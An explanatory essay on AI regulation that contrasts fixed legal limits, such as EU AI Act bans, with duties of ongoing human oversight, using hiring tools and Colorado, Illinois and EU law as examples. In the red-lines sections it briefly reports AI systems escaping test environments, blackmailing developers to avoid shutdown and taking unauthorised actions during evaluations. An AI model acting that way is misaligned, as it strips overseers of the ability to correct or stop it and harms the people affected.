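# Fixed Limits and Ongoing Human Control in AI Regulation

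## What separates a fixed limit from ongoing human control?

Much of AI regulation relies on fixed limits and ongoing human control. A legislature can set a fixed limit by deciding in advance what no system or firm may do, for instance by banning a use outright or setting a numerical maximum. It can also require people to monitor a system for as long as it runs, judge its output and correct it. A fixed limit puts most of the burden on the lawmaker, who has to foresee the harm, while ongoing control shifts much of that burden to the people around the system, who have to notice the harm in time.

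A *fixed limit* is a rule whose content lawmakers decide in advance, so following it takes little judgement later. Bans, numerical thresholds and prescribed designs are fixed limits. A *red line* is a fixed limit on a use or behaviour that lawmakers consider unacceptable whatever its benefits. *Ongoing human control* requires people to keep watching, judging and correcting an AI system or the firm behind it.

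### One hiring tool, regulated three ways

Suppose an employer feeds several hundred CVs into a tool that scores each one, and a recruiter interviews the applicants with the highest scores. Such tools are now common. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) reports that employers use AI agents to score and reject CVs before a person reads them. At least some of these tools are unreliable. Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources* (2026) and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI also scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions left out obvious information.

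A legislature that wanted to protect job applicants could ban employers from using AI to rank them, however accurate the ranking. Employers would need no expertise to obey the ban, and an inspector would mainly have to establish whether an employer had used such a tool. But the ban would also remove any tool that ranked applicants more fairly than a tired recruiter does.

The legislature could instead allow the tool but forbid it to use certain data. An earlier draft of Illinois's law on AI in employment came close to this. It barred employers using predictive analytics from considering an applicant's race, or a zip code as a proxy for race, in order to reject the applicant (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). Race and address often go together, so a tool that never sees an applicant's race may still pick up much of the same information from a zip code. The enacted version took effect on 1 January 2026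 and covers recruitment and hiring, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2025). It keeps the bar on using zip codes as a proxy and extends it to every protected class. It also regulates the result of the ranking, whatever data went into it, by forbidding employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against those classes (LegiScan, *IL HB3773*, summary).

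A legislature could also regulate the people around the tool instead of the tool and its data. It might require trained reviewers who can overrule a score, and a process for the employer to keep looking for ways the tool goes wrong. Under such a law, the employer still chooses which tool to buy and what data to give it. How well the law protects applicants depends on how well the reviewers and managers do their work, and on whether they still do it properly two years later.

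### The three levels of human control

"Human control" covers duties that fall on different people. *Operator control* is control by the person who uses or watches a running system and can override or stop it. In the hiring example, this person is the recruiter. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026 and which applies from January 2027, describes this role in unusual detail. When an automated score or ranking has materially influenced a rejection, the applicant may ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also look at the relevant evidence, understand the tool's purpose and limitations, and not "default to the system output".

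*Firm-level risk management* is a firm's continuing process of finding, reducing and re-checking the risks of its own AI. *Management-based regulation* obliges firms to plan, carry out and document such a process, without prescribing a particular design or result. Colorado's earlier AI act, from 2024, is an example. As Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes, it required firms that deployed high-risk systems to use reasonable care against discrimination and to show that care partly through a risk management policy and programme. The managers who run such a programme may never look at an individual applicant. They check the tool as a whole, for instance whether its scores shifted after the vendor's last update.

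*Regulator supervision* means that a public authority continually scrutinizes firms through audits, inspections or approvals. For example, an agency might license each ranking tool before anyone uses it, then examine the employer's records every year.

A law can require one of these levels without the others. Colorado's 2026 act replaced its 2024 act before firms had to comply with the earlier law, and narrowed the state's approach to transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. A rejected applicant in Denver will therefore be able to ask a person to review the decision, but the new act drops the broad duty to run a risk-management programme. A state could also do the reverse, requiring employers to test their tools for bias every quarter and write up the results, while still letting those tools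 reject applicants no recruiter has considered.

Public enforcement responds to violations, whereas a supervising regulator also checks firms that nobody has complained about. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the state's attorney general can bring actions against firms that break the 2026 act, but until 2030 must first give them 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation where that is possible.

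Writers use "control" and "oversight" differently. The EU AI Act uses *human oversight* for operator control of high-risk systems. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational steps that prevent failures before or while a system runs, and use "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. By their definitions, the Colorado applicant's right to have a rejection reviewed would count as oversight, because the review comes after the decision.

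They also find the same choice inside the machine. In their account, control requires either limits clearly defined beforehand or a person judging in real time what to allow. A fuel injector pump works too fast for human supervision, so engineers define its limits and program them in. When designers cannot define the limits completely, a person has to keep supervising the machine.

### Means and ends, narrow and broad

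Scholars of regulation had classified safety rules long before anyone wrote laws about hiring software. The most useful scheme here comes from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) recounts that the federal pipeline regulator had asked the Academies how regulators should choose among rule designs when the aim is to prevent rare but catastrophic accidents. The Academies' 2018 report sets out the scheme in its chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

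The scheme uses two distinctions. A rule can command *means*, the actions a firm must take or avoid, or *ends*, the results it must achieve or avoid. A rule is also *micro* if it targets one contributor to the problem and *macro* if it directs the firm's attention to the ultimate problem. Together these distinctions give four cells, and the hiring tool can appear in each.

| Cell | Example from the National Academies | A version for the hiring tool |
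|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at set intervals | Do not rank applicants with AI; do not use zip codes as a proxy for race; have a trained person review each rejection |
| Micro-ends | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels | Keep the difference between the average scores of equally qualified men and women below a set figure |
| Macro-means | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Run a risk-management programme for the tool |
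| Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Do not use AI that has a discriminatory effect |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Illinois rule on discriminatory effects belongs under macro-ends if the ultimate problem is discrimination by hiring tools, but it could go under micro-ends if the problem is workplace discrimination in general, to which the tools are one contributor among many.

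The grid's cells also don't match the division between fixed limits and human control. A duty to have a trained person review each rejection is a form of human control, but it belongs in the same cell as the valve requirement because it prescribes one specific action at one point in the process, much as a duty to inspect equipment at set intervals does. Firm-level risk management is in a different cell, macro-means. Regulator supervision has no cell, because the grid sorts the commands that firms must obey, and the National Academies treat permits, audits and inspections as ways of getting firms to obey them.

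The committee invented its awkward names because the usual ones mislead. Regulators use "performance-based" for emission limits, which are micro-ends rules, and also for management duties, which are macro-means rules and don't require any particular performance. "Prescriptive" has become a mildly critical term for micro-means rules, although a law that sets out how a firm must manage itself is prescriptive too.

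The National Academies describe typical strengths and weaknesses of each cell as a starting point for choosing among them. Micro-means rules are clear and easy to check, but they address the harm only indirectly. For example, an employer can stop using zip codes and still discriminate. Micro-ends rules address the harm more directly and let firms choose their own methods, but they work only if someone can measure the result reliably. Macro-means rules can work where outcomes are hard to measure, but the regulator needs the expertise to judge each firm's plan, and small firms may have to hire people to write one. Macro-ends rules target the harm itself, usually through penalties or liability after it occurs, but firms may underestimate the chance of having to pay.

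### Guardrails and leashes

Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the National Academies committee, later applied this scheme to AI with Colton Crum, a computer scientist. They proposed two metaphors in their 2025 paper, *Leashes, not guardrails*. A guardrail keeps cars to a course that somebody chose in advance, and it needs no human involvement once it is in place. A leash lets a dog explore, but it protects passers-by only while a person holds the other end firmly.

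Guardrails correspond to the micro-means and micro-ends cells, and leashes to the macro-means cell, which is management-based regulation. Liability for harm belongs in the macro-ends cell and is neither a guardrail nor a leash. Coglianese and Crum list proposals to ban AI from processing job applications and Italy's initial prohibition of ChatGPT as examples of guardrails, though they allow that a complete ban is more of a roadblock. They prefer leashes because they think AI is too varied and changes too fast for limits fixed in advance, a claim that needs separate examination.

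In the hiring example, Coglianese and Crum mean that the leash is held chiefly by the firm's managers and engineers, rather than by the recruiter at the screen. The managers and engineers may or may not decide, as part of their plan, to have people work alongside the tool. Coglianese and Crum add that a regulator has to watch the firms, because otherwise some will produce the required analyses and plans as a formality. Their leash is thus risk management by the firm, supervised by a regulator. A law that required only a human reviewer would be a leash in everyday speech, but on the grid it is a micro-means rule and so, by their definition, a guardrail.

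### Why the two are not opposites

That awkward case is common in practice. In the autumn of 2026 California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which concerns discipline and dismissal and so would not cover the ranking tool. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, calls it a ban on "AI-only firing decisions". Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, says it stops managers from using AI to discipline or fire workers "without human oversight". Both descriptions are accurate because the law sets a fixed limit that requires human control. A human must be involved in every dismissal, and managers may not decide case by case whether one is needed. Another law in the same package bans the use of AI to surveil or predict workers' emotional states, whether or not a supervisor oversees the software.

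Mixed rules of this kind are more complicated than they look because it is much harder to establish whether a person decided anything than whether they took part, which is usually on record. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made supplies only "a veneer of human oversight".

Colorado's attorney general tried to address this in rules adopted in November 2026 (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). If an employer looks at a tool's score before or during a hiring decision, the state presumes that the score influenced the outcome. An employer who disputes this needs evidence that the recruiter consulted other material, was not rushed, and was free to overrule the score. Assessing that evidence requires judgement, which the rule seemed to have made unnecessary.

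A plain ban also needs people to enforce it. Under the National Academies' definition, a regulator issues the command, monitors compliance and imposes the consequences when a firm disobeys. A state that banned AI ranking tools would need officials to take complaints and visit employers, and they would soon be arguing about which tools the ban covers. Colorado's act is not a ban, but it also has to specify which tools it covers. It exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis, as long as they do not use machine learning or language models. Under a ban, an official would have to decide what to do about an employer whose ordinary spreadsheet gained an AI feature in a software update.

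Management systems can also include fixed limits. Coglianese and Crum expect firms under a management duty, which they call a leash, to install their own guardrails, and they accept that a few legal guardrails can sit beside that duty where a risk is well understood. This mixture is normal in older industries. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* draws on case studies of pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway, where safety regulators in each country use all four types of rule.

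The difference between fixed limits and ongoing human control resembles an older legal distinction between *rules* and *standards*. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, is specified before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, sets an aim, and a court or an official decides later what it required in the particular case. Fixed limits are mostly rules, while laws on human control rely heavily on standards, such as "reasonable care" in Colorado's 2024 act and "meaningful" review in its successor. The two distinctions still differ, because a judge can apply a standard entirely after the fact, whereas a duty of ongoing control requires somebody to exercise judgement while the tool is still scoring applicants.

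## How do fixed limits on AI work in law?

A law can limit how people use an AI system, for example by banning employers from using AI to rank job applicants. It can also limit what a system is able to do, where people may run it and how developers build it, or specify in advance what people must do when a particular event occurs. Inspectors need different evidence for each kind of limit. They can visit an employer to learn how it uses a tool, but someone has to test the tool to learn what it can do.

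### Five things a limit can fix

Most fixed limits on AI restrict how it is used. For example, the EU AI Act bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The ban depends on what someone does with the score, so the rating software itself may be ordinary.

Other limits concern a *capability or behaviour*, whatever the system is for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes ethics principles in the United Arab Emirates that rule out AI autonomously hurting or deceiving humans. These principles are advisory, and binding limits of this kind are uncommon.

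A limit can also depend on a *place or domain*. Under the AI Act, a supermarket may not use cameras and AI to track whether its cashiers are happy. The ban does not stop the supermarket from using the system on customers, as long as it excludes staff.

Some limits require a *design feature*. Under the AI Act, providers of generative AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply if their systems were on the market before 2 August.

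A rule can also fix a *required response* rather than restrict the system itself. A Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts allows 72 hours for reporting an adverse event that involves generative AI. India's 2025 guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions that a system would otherwise take autonomously. Like California's rule on dismissals, they set a fixed limit that consists of human control.

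### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids anyone to place certain AI systems on the EU market, put them into service or use them, so it binds vendors as well as their customers. Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendments added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Members of the European Parliament passed the amending law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

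The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the original eight prohibitions. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Prohibited practice | What narrows the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | The technique must distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to |
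| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same conditions on distortion and harm |
| Social scoring | The resulting treatment must be unjustified, disproportionate or based on data from an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet or CCTV | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
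| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Exception for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets |
| Real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces | Three exceptions, with prior authorisation |
| Making or altering realistic intimate material of an identifiable person (new) | Applies only without the person's explicit consent; providers also escape it through adequate safeguards |
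| Making or altering child sexual abuse material (new) | The same allowance for safeguards, plus defences under national law |

None of the ten prohibitions is unconditional. In the new rule on intimate material, for example, lack of consent is one of the conditions, so the ban does not cover an app that undresses a photograph of someone who has freely and explicitly agreed to it. An online guide to the Act for firms, *Chapter II*, states that no assessment, documentation or consent can make a prohibited practice lawful, but this is true only once every condition of a prohibition is met.

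The new rules also treat providers differently from users. A provider may not sell a system intended to make the banned material. Nor may it sell one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material without significant technical modification. A user breaks the rules only by using a system in order to make the material, so an accidental result does not count. The European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An image generator with good filters in 2026 could therefore become illegal to sell a few years later if its maker did not keep the filters up to date. To enforce the ban, an authority has to judge the quality of a firm's safety work, much as it would under management-based regulation.

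A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches of the Act, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The 2026 amendments lowered the maximum for some fines on "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the definition of a small business, but did not change it for breaches of Article 5. The amendments also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms. If such a company ignores an order, the Office can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

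These figures are maximums, and the record of enforcement is short. About a year after the first prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them and that enforcement power was spread among many national bodies.

Lawmakers can also change the limits. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition at work, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. The Act requires the Commission to keep reviewing the list of prohibitions, and the European Parliament and the Council added the two newest ones because "nudification" apps had spread since they adopted the Act. Firms have to treat Article 5 as fixed at any given time, but lawmakers changed it once in the Act's first two years.

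### What an authority has to prove

Suppose an employer buys a tool that analyses applicants' faces and voices in recorded interviews and scores their enthusiasm. According to the European Commission, an authority would have to show that four conditions were all met to fine the employer or the vendor under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

It must show that somebody placed an AI system on the market, put it into service for this purpose or used it. This part is easy to prove because the vendor sold the tool and the employer used it.

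The authority must also show that the system infers emotions. The Commission distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion from it. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but software that concludes a presenter is happy is inferring an emotion. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so a system that warns a tired driver is outside the ban. The Commission does not let vendors avoid the ban by calling an emotion such as enthusiasm an "attitude". The authority would need to find out what the software computes, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

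The Commission reads the prohibition as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The prohibition's wording does not include this condition, but the Commission takes it from the Act's definition of "emotion recognition system" elsewhere. On this reading, which a court could reject, an employer may use AI to judge an applicant's enthusiasm from the wording of a cover letter, but not from the rhythm of the applicant's typing.

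The third condition concerns where the system is used. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include cars, temporary sites and online meetings, and to protect volunteers, trainees and job candidates as well as employees. The interview tool is therefore covered.

Finally, the authority must consider the exception for medical or safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on it to catch thieves. Medical use includes therapy with certified medical devices and help for a worker with autism. It does not cover checking a whole office for burnout, even if the employer means well. The interview tool does not qualify on either ground, but a chemical plant that monitors its operators' stress might. The Commission would allow this where a stressed or distracted worker poses a specific danger, as long as the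 plant does not reuse the data to assess performance. Even then, the monitoring must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the authority must consider whether something less intrusive would have worked.

The authority does not have to prove that the tool hurt anyone or was inaccurate, which spares it a long argument about harms and benefits. The Act's drafters seriously doubted the science of emotion recognition, but the ban would also apply to a tool that read emotions perfectly. The ban on manipulation is harder to enforce in this respect, because the authority must show that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely.

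The same difficulty returns in some of the Commission's examples. The Commission would let a call centre analyse its employees' emotions for personal training, provided that the results never reach the human resources department or affect anybody's job. The Act's text contains no such allowance. To check compliance, an inspector would have to keep tracing where the data goes inside the company.

### How exceptions bring judgement back into a ban

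The ban on real-time biometric identification goes much further in this direction. It stops police from, for instance, connecting the cameras in a railway station to software that compares every passer-by with a watchlist. The ban has exceptions for three purposes: conducting targeted searches for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects of specified offences.

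Police who want to use an exception must in principle get prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify the authorities each time they use it. The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them, and each state can allow all of them or only some. The same article can therefore be a near-total ban in one country and a permit system in another.

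If a child disappears near a station one evening, police might ask a judge to let them run live face recognition there until midnight. Finding the child is plainly a permitted purpose, but the judge must still decide whether the search is necessary, given what else the police could do. If they ask to search every station in the city, the judge must also decide whether the search is still targeted. EU legislators could not have answered these questions when they passed the AI Act in 2024. They prohibited police from using live face recognition by default and gave the decision about exceptions to someone outside the police force. That protects passers-by better than leaving the choice to the officers who want the footage, but how much better depends on how carefully judges read the applications.

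The Commission accepts that the whole of Article 5 requires "a case-by-case assessment", and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the phrase in *Prohibited practices*. For many firms, it will be obvious whether a prohibition applies. Judgement is needed mostly in borderline cases, and each exception a legislature adds creates more of them.

### The campaign for international red lines

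Article 5 mostly protects individuals from what companies and public bodies do to them with AI. A separate campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, addresses much larger dangers. In September 2025 it called on governments to reach an international political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The Future Society, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence lead the campaign. They want independent third parties to evaluate models before release, and an international body with the power to audit developers and certify that they comply.

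Schwab and colleagues report that the campaign's workshops converged on six domains: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, and help with developing or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ("uplift"). Loss of control covers systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down.

A policy meeting in 2025, the Seventh Athens Roundtable, produced a longer list. Its participants agreed that seven areas need red lines:

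- the safety of children, together with psychological exploitation and mass manipulation
- AI that escapes human control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers
- AI able to carry out cyberattacks
- critical infrastructure run autonomously by AI
- military escalation and lethal autonomous weapons
- human rights and justice

The main difference is that none of the Global Call's six corresponds to human rights and justice, although the campaign names mass surveillance as an example of something to prohibit.

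Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, backed the idea in an address to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called on the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on what the technology should never be permitted to do. He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Both kinds of behaviour had already been reported. OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, and several labs had published evaluations in which models resorted to something like blackmail. Türk also asked "where is the action?", with less than four months left before the Global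 Call's deadline.

### How national law compares

Negotiators of an international agreement could start from prohibitions that countries already have. Schwab and colleagues examined whether enough of these exist. They studied twenty jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. In June and July 2026, they searched each jurisdiction's official sources and coded every relevant provision from its full text, using AI for part of the extraction. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing a specified search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

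Researchers found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Of these, 90 prohibit a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the limits on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the limits on capability. One prohibition in the whole collection concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. When several jurisdictions address the same danger, their approaches are incompatible. To prevent loss of control, for example, New South Wales asks government agencies about kill switches and limits on self-replication, while India asks in its guidelines for human approval of critical actions.

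Some existing prohibitions also fall outside the proposed limits. Eight of the provisions that the researchers drew from Article 5, including those on face scraping and police face recognition, fit none of the Global Call's six domains. Those domains cover 43% of the prohibitions in the study, and the Athens domains cover 54%. Countries have mostly prohibited things that they could already prohibit under their existing law on crime, online safety or fundamental rights.

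The prohibitions also often do not specify who would detect a breach, and 56% have this gap. Absolute bans are the most likely to have it. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no detection mechanism, often because they appear in criminal statutes or ethics charters that rely on complaints and ordinary policing. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

One of the study's five authors works at The Future Society, which helps lead the Global Call, but the results are hardly favourable to the campaign. Some of the gaps may be smaller than they look. The researchers excluded defence and national security law, where a government might well put its rules on AI and weapons. They also counted only texts that specifically address AI, which leaves out ordinary laws against making nerve agents, even though those laws apply to someone who makes them with a chatbot's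 help. The sample excludes the United States and China, so the study cannot show what the two countries that build most of the leading models would accept.

### Why a capability is harder to test than a use

Schwab and colleagues stress one clear advantage of limits on capability, which is that an evaluator can test a model before its release, whereas an authority can punish a forbidden use only after somebody has committed it. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A contract, a log or a witness can prove that an employer used an emotion-reading tool, and one successful demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous. Even a hundred failed attempts do not prove that the model is unable to do it, because a different prompt, an extra tool or further training might succeed.

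Dangerous capabilities are also usually a matter of degree. Almost any chatbot can provide some biology that would interest a weapon-maker, and so can any university library. A workable limit has to state how much additional help is too much. To measure that help, an evaluator must compare what people achieve with and without the model. Schwab and colleagues found such tests in only two of the 136 evaluation provisions they collected, and no prohibition in their study takes effect at a set capability threshold. Some lawmakers use the amount of computing power used in training as a rough substitute for such a threshold. Independent evaluators examine leading models before release, but under voluntary arrangements with developers, who often give them days rather than weeks.

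The EU's new rules on intimate material show that lawmakers can write a testable limit on what a system produces. An inspector can enter a prompt, look at the picture and repeat the attempt, which fits the requirement that the outcome be "reproducible". For child sexual abuse material, testing would itself involve making illegal material, so the European Parliament and Council had to allow legitimate testing. Evaluators checking whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent have to rely on partial tasks and on expert opinion about what the results imply, because they cannot carry the project through to the end.

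Testing for the behaviours that Türk described may cause the event that the rule is meant to prevent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

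## What must a law require for humans to stay in control?

A law that relies on people to control AI must specify who supervises a system, what that person can see and change, how the firm behind the system keeps checking it, and what officials may demand from the firm. The EU AI Act imposes duties at all three levels of control (supervisor, firm and officials), but only for systems that it classes as *high-risk*. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, credit scoring, education or the courts (Annex III lists these uses). Others are high-risk because they belong to products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I lists these laws).

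The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In the hiring example, the vendor of the ranking tool is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Neither has to comply with the high-risk duties yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

### What a supervisor must be able to do

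Article 14 of the Act mainly binds the vendor. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor must also supply it in a way that enables the supervising person to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
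- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state

Most of these abilities depend on how the vendor builds the tool. A recruiter who sees only "62 out of 100" can't interpret the score, so the vendor might show which parts of the CV lowered it and warn that the tool handles foreign qualifications badly. An override is useless if the tool has already emailed the rejection. A ranking tool is easy to stop safely because the worst result is that CVs go unread, but an AI system that controls a ventilator has to stop in a way that keeps the patient breathing.

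Automation bias is harder to prevent through design, because a tired recruiter may ignore a warning that the vendor puts on the screen. The Act also qualifies all five abilities with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate (the share of harmful outputs that a supervisor stops).

Human oversight can include fixed limits. *Recital 73*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system cannot override. For example, a vendor could build the ranking tool so that it cannot send a rejection by itself.

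The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend the tool and tell the vendor and the authorities. Employers can easily neglect to give overseers enough authority. A well-trained recruiter who needs a manager's signature to overrule a score will probably stop asking for it after a while.

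The 2026 amendments did not change the duty to assign competent people, as the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. They softened a separate duty concerning staff in general. Firms must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

An outsider cannot easily check whether a supervisor has the required abilities. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, not just someone who is present. An inspector can see that the employer appointed a supervisor and paid for a course, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls such procedural evidence "a poor proxy" for the ability itself. To get better evidence, an inspector could slip some deliberately wrong scores into the recruiter's queue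 and count how many the recruiter corrected, but neither article requires such a test.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes the live face recognition that Article 5 restricts for police. Suppose a football stadium lawfully uses such a system to spot banned fans. The stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so a second steward cannot just copy the first one's answer.

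But the two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception may remove the check where a mistake does the most damage. Article 26 keeps a weaker safeguard for searches of recorded footage, which bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

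### Approving decisions and watching over a system

Suppose the ranking tool drafts a rejection letter for every applicant with a low score. The employer could set it to hold each letter until a recruiter approves it, or to send each letter at six o'clock unless a recruiter stops it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first recruiter to a gate and the second to a switch. Approval is *constitutive* because no rejection can take effect without it. The power to stop a letter is *corrective* because the process produces a result by default, which the recruiter can only prevent or change.

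A well-known scale of automation places a computer that acts if a person approves one step below a computer that gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between these steps, and that the scale obscures this difference.

Requiring a person's approval gives stronger control than a veto in one respect, because nothing happens when that person is absent. If a recruiter is off sick, a tool that needs approval sends no rejection letters, whereas a tool that waits only for a veto sends every letter on its list. But a recruiter who spends ten seconds on each of 400 rejections can approve them all in a little over an hour without reading a single CV, and the applicants will receive the same letters that a fully automatic tool would have sent.

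Baum and Laux define a *human overseer* as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor an AI system and is in a position to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They conclude that a person who rubber-stamps decisions is not overseeing them. They accept that it is hard to say how much reduction counts as "substantial", because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

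Their distinction reveals a weakness in an older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards may include a right to obtain human intervention, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission.

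Read literally, Article 22 applies only if no person took part in the decision, so it covers the tool that sends its letters at six o'clock but not the one that waits for a click. Baum and Laux therefore think that Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better. It does not require a person to approve every decision, but it does require that a person be able to oversee the system effectively.

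Courts and legislatures can narrow this gap. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a hiring score might also count, even if a recruiter sends the letter. The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with a test of "meaningful human involvement", which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*.

The European Commission proposed changing the EU's Article 22 in a separate package of amendments to privacy law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise between national governments appears to have dropped that change. As of August 2026, the European Parliament had not taken a position on the package and the existing rules remained in force, according to the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY.

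Baum and Laux treat human oversight as corrective by definition, which does not fit the whole of Article 14. The article requires a two-person check before anyone may act on a face recognition match. It also mentions systems that only give recommendations to a human decision-maker, whose decision is a necessary step. Baum and Laux can reply that one person may both decide each case and watch for faults in the system. But they warn that the person who has to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it.

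Long use of a system can also weaken a supervisor's independence. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who can overrule an AI warning system, but whose idea of a dangerous patient has come to depend on the system's predictions. A recruiter who has used the ranking tool for three years might likewise start to read CVs the way the tool scores them. Baum and Laux suggest having someone elsewhere in the organisation review patterns across many decisions, and having the system flag cases where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

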